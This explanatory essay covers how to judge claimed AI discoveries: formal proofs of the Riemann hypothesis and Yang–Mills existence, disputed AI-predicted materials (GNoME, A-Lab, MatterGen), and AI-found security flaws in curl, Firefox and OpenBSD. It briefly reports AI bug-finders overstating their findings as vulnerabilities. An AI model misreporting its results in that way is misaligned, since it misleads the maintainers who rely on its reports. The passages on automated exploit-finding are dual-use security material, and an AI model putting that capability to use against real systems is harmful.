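Expert judgment can matter even when a computer has checked the proof. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

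A kernel can confirm that an object satisfies a list of conditions, but only people who know the subject can say whether those conditions match what physicists and mathematicians mean by a quantum theory. This is Buzzard's first question again, and it is much harder to answer here than for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement takes two lines.

The committee's verdict covers half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that there is a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also says that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

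### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of his proof. Conrad told the *New York Times* that releasing it in that state was "frankly completely outrageous", and others have argued that such a document is not really a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. In principle, each reader can go through the argument alone. The proof therefore has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that a formal proof is a widely recognized ideal of certainty. But they think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from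 a proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or answer for it, and that AI companies are promoting technical validity at the expense of clarity and accountability. It also says that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct.

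Persiflage replies that a proof once could not exist without its author's understanding, but that having a proof and understanding it are now "clearly two quite different things." If Alpöge had a correct proof he did not fully understand, throwing it away would have helped nobody. Daniel Litt compares AI mathematics to a library containing every possible book. Persiflage uses this comparison to say that Alpöge found the book with the proof, and other people can now try to read it. A commenter on the post adds that no single person understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted long before anyone put it in Lean.

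The reply is convincing on whether the theorem is true. The Association wrote its statement on the day of the announcement, before the communities had certified the proof, and no long proof meets the standard of "full certainty". Readers also don't have to take somebody's word for a Lean proof. Sutherland published instructions for repeating the con-leche check, which anyone can do on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory and which takes under four minutes on a fast machine. By contrast, almost everybody who believed the 940-page manuscript on November 20 was relying on Conrad's judgment, as Vakil openly was.

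But De Toffoli and Duede are right that running a checker is different from following an argument. A successful check gives a mathematician no idea *why* the zeros are on the line, and no method to use on the next problem. This affects how much the result matters, not whether it is correct. A reader can be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still say that the work of explaining it has barely started. Persiflage reaches much the same conclusion, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin."

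That work has moved quickly, but the hardest part remains. A day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof. He wrote the guide with several AI models and extended it to 265 pages the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map, divides the argument similarly. Deriving the Riemann hypothesis from the inequality takes fairly familiar analysis, and the difficulty is in the arithmetic needed to prove the inequality.

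*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It also stops before the central arithmetic bound, which is only in the Lean code.

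## Checking a claimed new material

No program can certify a new material the way Lean certifies a proof, because part of the evidence has to come from a furnace and a measuring instrument. A claim to have discovered one has to pass five tests:

1. A calculation predicts that the compound is stable.
2. Somebody makes it.
3. Measurements show that the sample really is that compound.
4. The compound differs from those already known.
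5. It does something useful.

Two announcements from November 2023 show how easily a claim can seem to have passed more of these tests than it has. Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted millions of new crystals. On the same day, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that its robotic A-Lab had made dozens of new compounds, using GNoME to help choose its targets.

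### The energy test for stability

A crystal is stable if rearranging its atoms into other compounds would not lower their energy. Researchers usually estimate the crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to calculate how strongly a given arrangement of atoms holds together. They then compare it with the energy of the lowest-energy mixture of other substances that contains the same elements in the same proportions.

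Here is an example with invented numbers. The pure elements A and B have an energy of zero, and the known compound AB has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The candidate is A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −200 meV per atom. If A₃B is at −230 meV per atom, it is 30 meV below the competing mixture and should be stable. If it is at −180 meV per atom, it should break up into AB and A.

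On a graph of energy against composition, the most stable compounds form the corners of a lower boundary called the *convex hull*. A compound passes the energy test if it lies on the hull rather than above it.

The hull moves whenever somebody adds a better compound, which explains GNoME's two headline numbers. The system found 2.2 million structures below the previous hull, but many of these competed with one another, and only about 380,000 were still on the hull after all of them were added. Google DeepMind (2023) accurately described the 380,000 as materials "that we predict to be stable". But 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* recounts that the company's press release compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge and was titled "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning", which describes at most the first of the five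 tests.

The energy test is also imperfect. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) points out that many compounds on the calculated hull are hard to make and some above it occur in nature. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite. Databases can also give different energies for the same compound. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples. Two databases put a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium 12 and 9 meV below the hull, while a third puts it 4 meV above. For a compound of titanium, platinum and silicon, one database gives 5 meV below the hull and another gives 90 meV above. The researchers tried to make both compounds and got neither in the predicted form.

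### Why an accurate model can produce mostly false finds

Stable compounds are rare among the candidates a computer can generate, so even a good model for finding them may flag more unstable compounds than stable ones. For example, if 1% of 100,000 candidates are stable, and a model flags 90% of the stable ones and 2% of the rest, it flags 900 stable compounds and 1,980 unstable ones.

| | Flagged as stable | Not flagged | Total |
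|---|---|---|---|
| Really stable | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Really unstable | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 97.9% of the candidates, but only 900 of the 2,880 it flags are stable, a precision of about 31% (the formula is in the section on false announcements). Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

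Small errors in energy matter most close to the hull. If a model's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 20 meV, a compound that is really 20 meV above the hull will appear on or below it about 16% of the time. A search usually generates many more compounds slightly above the hull than below it, so these errors produce many false positives.

GNoME's developers reduced this problem by recalculating the promising candidates with DFT. That can remove the AI model's errors, but not those of DFT. To find DFT's errors, somebody has to try to make the compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. The table also includes earlier tests that they review.

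| Candidates tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 compounds from one chemical family | 15 formed as predicted, none of them reported before |
| 15 sulfides and selenides | None formed |
| Six oxide systems | New compounds in one system, but not the predicted ones |
| 16 targets from a database | Seven made, six of them already known |
| 34 targets from three databases | Three new compounds formed as predicted |

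The success rates range from 94% to zero, so no single base rate fits every prediction. The researchers suggest that the 15 successes came from a family whose chemistry people already understand well. For a compound picked from a large database, a better starting point is the 9% rate in the last row (3 out of 34), with a plausible range of about 2% to 24%.

That figure covers attempts to make new compounds with one technique, so it doesn't show that the other 31 cannot exist. The Florida team melted the elements together with an electric arc and reheated some of the samples for a week. Another recipe might produce some of the compounds that this one didn't.

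It also helps to ask what "success" means, as the oxide test shows. The test produced a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, counts it as a new crystal found with the help of AI. By the Florida team's stricter standard, the prediction failed because the compound was not the one predicted. An AI system can therefore help researchers decide where to look even if its predictions are wrong.

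### Ordered and disordered crystals

Ten of the 34 Florida targets failed because, although the right elements formed a crystal, some of them mixed at random instead of taking their predicted positions. The usual energy calculation does not account for this mixing.

In ordinary salt, for example, potassium can replace some of the sodium. In an *ordered* crystal, each metal would have its own positions in a regular pattern. In a *disordered* crystal, the two metals are distributed at random over the same positions. The framework is equally regular in both cases.

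Heat favors disorder. When two elements mix in equal amounts on the same positions, the mixing lowers the free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature, by up to

k × T × ln 2 per mixed atom,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making such compounds, this is about 76 meV. An ordered arrangement has to beat the random one by more than that to survive, and similar elements rarely differ enough. But DFT calculations usually describe crystals at absolute zero, where the term vanishes. They therefore tend to favor order in compounds that would be disordered in a real furnace.

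Disorder matters for novelty as well as stability. A computer can assign the atoms of a known disordered crystal to fixed positions in many ways and list each arrangement as a new compound. A laboratory that follows the recipe for one of these compounds will probably make the known crystal.

### GNoME under review

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found this problem throughout GNoME's results. They examined the first 250 entries in a public collection of about 2,000, then ten chosen at random from the full list of 384,870. One entry assigned terbium and samarium to separate positions, although the two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size and would almost certainly mix.

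For all ten random entries, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually a more symmetrical one. This doesn't prove that the ten compounds were known, because a new combination of elements can adopt an old structure. The sample is also small. Even if about a quarter of the list, or 100,000 entries, had no such counterpart, about one in 20 random samples of ten would contain only entries that had one. But the result suggests that most of the list consists of variations on known crystals.

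Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the list, and few are likely to ever have a practical use.

The reviewers found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility." They still thought the underlying approach was sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, although they had not found any. A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company stood by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reported.

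Jakob and colleagues later tried to measure the problem across the whole list. They trained AI models on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of crystals that people have made and measured. Some form of disorder appears in 47% of its entries. The models learned to predict from a chemical formula whether elements would share positions. On crystals held back for testing, the two main versions were right 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 65% for calling every crystal ordered. The researchers estimated that 80–84% of GNoME's stable predictions would be disordered. The University of Bayreuth said that the "vast majority" of the materials could therefore have markedly different properties from those predicted.

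The estimate is uncertain because GNoME's compounds are unlike those the models were trained on. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a separate model to select the GNoME structures that a laboratory could probably make. Among those with four elements, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that people have made. But that difference also makes widespread disorder more plausible, since 39,067 of the 45,195 structures with three or more metals had at least one pair of metals similar enough in size to swap places.

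If the 80–84% estimate is right, roughly 60,000 to 76,000 of GNoME's predictions would be ordered. That would be a very useful list for chemists, though much shorter than the press release suggested. Some of the disordered ones could also be useful, but somebody would have to recalculate their properties.

#### Duplicates and the calls for retraction

Duplicate entries, like disorder, can make a list of crystals count the same material twice. In December 2025, Chemical & Engineering News reported that GNoME's *Nature* paper was facing calls for retraction over duplicates. A forum post, *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, reproduces the article. Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues had found 1,224 pairs of identical structures in the GNoME database, plus 43 triplets and one quadruplet. More than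 10% of the stable structures might also be near-duplicates of existing crystals.

Keeping only one copy of each exact duplicate would remove about 1,300 entries, or 0.3% of the list. That hardly changes the total, but the duplicates show that nobody had run a basic check before publication. The near-duplicates could affect some 38,000 entries, and whether to remove them depends on what counts as a new crystal.

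Defining when two crystals are the same is hard. A computer file describes a crystal by a small repeating box of atoms, and infinitely many boxes can describe the same crystal. Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma*, calls two crystals the same only if one can be moved onto the other so that every atom matches exactly. If small differences were allowed, he argues, a long enough chain of them could make any two crystals "the same". Measurements always contain some error, so he recommends reporting a distance between crystals instead of a yes or no. Staff of the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, in IUCr's *Duplicate dilemma*, also ask whether duplicates are necessarily bad. Two entries for one crystal in an experimental database may be separate measurements, and the second can confirm the first, whereas a duplicate in a list of claimed discoveries only inflates the count.

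Automatic matching can mistake distinct materials for duplicates or fail to recognize a known one. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) combines 14.6 million structures and uses a digital fingerprint to find duplicates. For one library of zeolites, which are porous minerals, the fingerprint alone would have merged 126,578 distinct frameworks into 281, so the database's builders used a more detailed key. They left out disordered crystals, in which atomic positions are shared by different elements or only partly filled, so the fingerprint cannot match a predicted compound to a known disordered crystal. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) warns that such omissions lead researchers to overestimate how much they have discovered. A newer method, *SWORD* (2026), can also compare disordered crystals. In a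 test on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), it found a group of 290 entries for essentially the same disordered crystal.

### What X-rays can show

Once a laboratory has made a powder, it usually identifies the crystals in it by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form parallel layers, which reflect X-rays. At most angles the reflections cancel out, but at certain angles they reinforce one another and produce a peak. The condition for a peak is

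wavelength = 2 × spacing between layers × sin(half the angle of deflection)

The positions of the peaks therefore give the distances between layers, and their heights give information about which atoms are where. In *Rietveld refinement*, an analyst proposes a structure, and a program adjusts its details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible.

A good fit does not prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce the same pattern. A powder may also contain several compounds whose peaks overlap. A model with more adjustable numbers tends to fit better whether or not it is true. The analyst therefore has to check how well the known alternatives fit.

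Sometimes a known compound fits the X-ray pattern as well as the claimed new material does. One of A-Lab's targets had tin and antimony in fixed positions, while a known compound has the two mixed at random. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so the two structures produce almost identical patterns. The likelihood ratio of a good fit, comparing the new material with the known one, is then about 1.

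### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab's robots weigh and mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Software then identifies the products and, if the target has not formed, chooses a new recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. The paper's title originally had "novel materials" instead of "inorganic materials".

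Robert Palgrave of University College London raised objections within days, and he joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton to examine the results in detail. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed 43 compounds, including two that A-Lab had made with human help. In seven cases, the target made up less than half of the sample. They checked the other 36 for four kinds of error and found that 35 had at least one.

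| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the elements were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, shows how the reanalysis worked. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel follow a pattern that repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). With the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula above gives a peak at about 21.1 degrees. If the metals mix at random, an equivalent layer lies halfway between repeats, and its reflection cancels the peak. The peak was missing from A-Lab's measurements.

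The size of the crystal's repeating unit supported the same conclusion. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures of the two it changes steadily with the proportions. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, and the recipe called for 25% nickel. The robots had apparently made a well-known mixture in the recipe's proportions.

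Five other targets were ordered versions of lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of A-Lab's products was new, though they praised the robotics and the software's choice of recipes.

The mistake began with how A-Lab defined "new". It chose compounds that the Materials Project, a large database of calculated crystals, marked as theoretical because they were missing from the ICSD. But the Materials Project contains no disordered crystals, and the ICSD lacks many known compounds. A target could therefore count as new because the databases described its known form differently or omitted it.

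#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could analyze the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. But she agreed with Palgrave that many of the X-ray patterns from supposedly different products were identical.

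In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After analyzing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The success rate is now 36 of 57, or 63%. Kurlin observes that they crossed out almost every use of "novel" and "discovery".

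The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, the main reason the paper made news, but it doesn't settle whether A-Lab identified its compounds correctly. It maintains that 36 identifications were correct, whereas the critics thought most were wrong. They disagree partly over definitions, since Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the corrected count treats partly disordered versions of a target as successes. By that standard, A-Lab showed that robots can choose recipes and make many requested compounds, at least approximately, but not that they had discovered any.

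The two sides used the same measurements, so more data of the same kind would not have ended the dispute. It would have helped to agree beforehand on whether a disordered version counted as a success, just as mathematicians agree on a theorem's statement before checking its proof.

### MatterGen's tantalum compound

In January 2025, Microsoft published MatterGen, an AI system that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers requested a material that is hard to compress, and the system generated TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They made a disordered version of it and measured its resistance to compression, which was within 20% of the target.

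Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalyzed the published X-ray data and concluded that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a disordered crystal with the same structure in 1971, and that crystal was in the reference data Microsoft used to check for novelty. The known and predicted compounds differ mainly in their proportion of tantalum, which makes up half of the metal atoms in the known compound and one-third in the predicted one. By Juelsholt's analysis, tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms in the sample, closer to the known compound.

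The two analyses reached different proportions from the same measurements because they treated atomic vibration differently. Atoms in a crystal always vibrate, which weakens some X-ray peaks. Microsoft's model set this vibration to zero, which is physically impossible, and the program compensated by changing the proportions of the metals. Juelsholt's version also fits the data better. He acknowledges that his own figure could be wrong, because the published data don't include a full description of the instrument.

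Whether MatterGen found something new depends partly on what counts as new. Nobody had reported this exact composition. But tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this structure, so one could generate an unlimited number of "new" compounds by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would accept a new ratio as a discovery if it had especially good properties. This one does not, since its resistance to compression is 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) also treats the case as a sign that disorder remains difficult for AI systems that generate crystals.

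Microsoft's team deserves some credit for acknowledging the problem of disorder in its paper and for publishing the data that made the reanalysis possible. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the team had described as probably disordered. He did not contact the team before publishing, so his paper does not include its response.

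### What outside laboratories have confirmed

The best outside support for GNoME is Google DeepMind's report that laboratories around the world had independently made 736 of its structures. The chemists weren't trying to test GNoME and had no reason to favor it, so the matches are good evidence that it can predict real crystals. They don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other predictions laboratories tried and failed to make. The 736 are also about 0.2% of the 380,000 and probably not typical of them, since chemists tend to work on compounds they expect to form. Others had already made these compounds, so they can't be counted as new materials discovered by GNoME.

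The Florida experiments provide more recent evidence about computed predictions in general. Two of the three new compounds combine platinum and silicon with titanium or zirconium, and both formed in the structure that every database listing them had predicted. After a week at 1,000 °C, they made up 91% and 97% of their samples. The third, a compound of gadolinium, platinum and germanium, formed in the structure that one database predicted, but the database from which the team chose it had predicted a different one.

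The disorder model by Jakob and colleagues also did fairly well in these experiments. It put the probability of disorder at 20% or less for the three new compounds and above 50% for most of the ten targets that came out disordered. But several targets with a very low probability of disorder broke up into other compounds, so the model helps predict only one kind of failure.

AI-run laboratories have become faster since 2023, and their claims now extend beyond crystals. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An OpenAI agent connected to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The company Lila Sciences says its system developed an experimental cancer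 treatment for about 1% of the usual cost, but the article notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. A claim about cost or yield is easier to test than a claim of novelty, because another laboratory can run the same recipe and compare the result.

### Evidence to ask for

Reporting standards for such claims are still developing. Several chemical societies already require authors to report the structure and composition of a new compound. *Trust Not Verify?* (2024) calls for standard procedures for checking materials data before others reuse them, and the US National Science Foundation is working on common standards for the equipment, software and data of automated laboratories. A-Lab's newer software sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert. Until there is an agreed standard, a reader can use the following list.

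| Test | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Predicted stable | The distance from the hull in more than one database, the number of candidates screened, and an estimate of the risk of disorder |
| Actually made | The full recipe, the number of failed attempts, and the share of the sample that is the target compound |
| Correctly identified | The raw X-ray data, fits for known and disordered alternatives as well as for the target, and a separate measurement of the composition |
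| Different from known compounds | A search that includes disordered crystals and older papers, and a description of how the compound differs from its nearest known relative |
| Useful | A measured property, compared with the best existing material for the same purpose |

Searching the literature takes more care than querying a database. The Florida team used the databases' labels to screen out known compounds, but a later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the 34 targets. One of the three was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

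If a laboratory can provide only one item, the raw X-ray data may be the most valuable, since other chemists can use them to test explanations the laboratory did not consider. Juelsholt could download Microsoft's measurements, but Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct A-Lab's from the graphs in its paper, and they warned that this made the data less accurate.

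## Checking a claimed security vulnerability

A software vulnerability is usually quicker to confirm than a new material, because anyone with the same version of the program can try to repeat the demonstration. But people use the word "vulnerability" for anything from a slip that no outsider could trigger to a flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer. To find out where a claim falls in that range, ask five questions in this order:

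| Question | What settles it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw exist? | A crash or other demonstration that somebody else can repeat on the released program | An argument that the code looks wrong |
| Can an attacker reach it? | A demonstration that starts from something an outsider controls, in an ordinary installation | A crash in one piece of the program, run by itself |
| Can an attacker exploit it in practice? | A working attack with the usual defenses switched on | A working attack in a test program without them |
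| How severe is it? | The maintainers' rating, on a published scale | The finder's own rating |
| Did anyone already know of it? | A search of public registers and of the project's past reports | The finder's belief that it is new |

The program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, are usually the best source of answers. They know how others use the program, and they have little reason to exaggerate flaws in their own work. Their explicit confirmation is stronger evidence than a fix. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in *Daniel's week* for April 24, 2026 that his project fixes every problem it learns about, big or small. So a fix in curl shows that something was wrong, but not that it was dangerous.

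An entry in the main public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), shows that an authorized organization accepts the flaw as a vulnerability. It doesn't show how easy the flaw is to exploit. A missing entry is only weak evidence against a recent claim, because entries often appear some time after the discovery.

Far fewer flaws pass the later questions than the first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points. It caused 595 crashes on the two lowest of five severity levels and took full control of the program in ten cases. An announcement of this test could therefore give a number about 60 times higher if it counted crashes rather than takeovers.

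### Curl's two floods of reports

Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Stenberg has written for years about the security reports the project receives, and his posts are one of the best public records of how AI bug-finding has changed.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg described a stream of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. About 20% of that year's submissions looked to him like "AI slop", and by early July only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

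Curl was then running a bug bounty, which pays people for valid reports. A bounty also tempts people to send reports they can't check, because the sender loses almost nothing if a report is wrong, although the maintainers lose a good deal of time. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026 "in order not to drown", as *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had produced with AI.

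The reports soon improved. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the change to about March, and his April post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), includes the heading "No more AI slop". daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), says that nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at about 15–16%. By late May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying their quality was "way higher than ever before."

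If the number of reports doubles and the share that are real triples, the maintainers have about six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with. This is another case of a reader's prior estimate of how likely a claim is to be real going out of date within months.

Individual batches still varied widely. In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for June 12.

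| What curl received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| All submissions in 2025 up to early July | About 5% |
| Reports in spring 2026 | About 15–16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview's findings | 1 of 5 |
| The Trail of Bits list | 1 of 22 by June 12 |
| A batch of AI findings in mid-2026 | 5 of 45 |

#### Two false-positive rates for one batch

The 45 findings in the last row show why a "false-positive rate" needs a definition. According to Stenberg (2026), 36 of them were "just bugs", meaning real mistakes that do not endanger security. Three were not bugs. One was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

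Of the 45 reports, 4 (9%) described something that wasn't a bug, and 40 (89%) described something that wasn't a vulnerability. Depending on the definition, either figure could be the false positive rate, so the seller of a bug-finding tool could truthfully quote 9% and a critic 89%. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", much as agents in other fields overstate their results. He also noted that curl had raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, which may explain part of the difference from earlier batches.

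The same distinction explains how Stenberg could praise the reports in April while confirming so few. His *Daniel's week* for April 11, 2026, covers a week in which the project received seven reports and confirmed one. He considered the quality high, but many reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that they could rest. Their silence about a report that summer was therefore not evidence against it. When maintainers are overloaded, a reader should give little weight to a missing confirmation until the maintainers have had a fair chance to check the report.

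### Firefox and the Linux kernel

People from dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django, reported the same trend as curl in a poll Stenberg ran on the social network Mastodon, according to the daily.dev summary. An open poll can't measure how much the reports improved, but it shows that the improvement reached far beyond one project.

Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6, a model released before Mythos Preview, had found in the browser. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 were true positives.

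Anthropic's 112 out of 112 and curl's 11% measure different things. Anthropic counted reports of real bugs, while Stenberg counted only bugs that qualify as vulnerabilities. Anthropic also concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors while the program runs, so the researchers could discard mistaken reports before anyone at Mozilla saw them. Logic flaws, such as a missing check on who may read a file, have no equally dependable tool to detect them, so the record for memory errors shouldn't be assumed to hold for them.

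### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had already found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organizations access through its Project Glasswing program so that they could secure their software first.

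The search for flaws worked as follows:

1. A copy of the model read part of a program's code and looked for possible flaws.
2. It ran the program to test its suspicions, then wrote a report with a demonstration or concluded that there was no flaw.
3. Another copy of the model read the report and judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting".
4. For the most serious findings, professional security contractors checked the report by hand.
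5. Anthropic sent the reports that passed to the maintainers.

The second copy of the model may miss the same errors as the first, so the demonstration and the contractors' review are better evidence than the second copy's approval.

By the time of the announcement, contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model can judge severity, although Anthropic hired the contractors, and agreement about severity is not the same as a maintainer confirming the vulnerability.

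Maintainers had completely fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so in April the claim of "thousands" depended almost entirely on Anthropic's own process. The low figure does not count against the claim, because Anthropic had been testing the model for only about a month and was deliberately sending reports slowly enough for maintainers to handle.

The examples Anthropic published were more modest than its summary, and the company was candid about their limits. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over a network. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit and did not consider critical. It found a real memory error in a program that runs virtual machines, but could not turn it into a working attack.

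Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated part of the browser but lacked its sandbox and other defenses. The comparison is still fair because both models faced the same target, but it does not show that either could have broken into an ordinary user's browser.

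Anthropic reported that its search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

### What a checked sample can show

Anthropic wrote that if the contractors' results held for the remaining findings, it would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. Readers often have to make the same kind of inference, because nobody can check every finding in a large batch by hand.

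Suppose somebody checks 100 findings and all of them are real. Let q be the share of false findings in the whole batch. If the 100 are a random sample from a much larger batch, the chance that none of them is false is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% if q is 1%, about 5% if q is 3%, and 0.6% if q is 5%. A clean sample is therefore quite likely when 1% of the batch is false and very unlikely when 5% is. The usual 95% limit is the value of q at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%:

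(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%

A 3% false rate in a batch of 5,000 findings would mean 150 false ones. When a sample contains no false findings, dividing three by the number of findings checked gives nearly the same limit.

| Findings checked | False ones among them | Upper limit for the batch (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
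| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

By this calculation, the 112 confirmed Firefox bugs would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.6% among similar bugs.

These limits are valid only for a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 findings come with a repeatable crash and are all real, while the other 4,000 are supported only by a written argument and 30% of them are false. The batch then contains 1,200 false findings, or 24%. Somebody who checks 100 of the findings with crashes will find no false ones and conclude that at most 3% of the batch is false. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included false findings.

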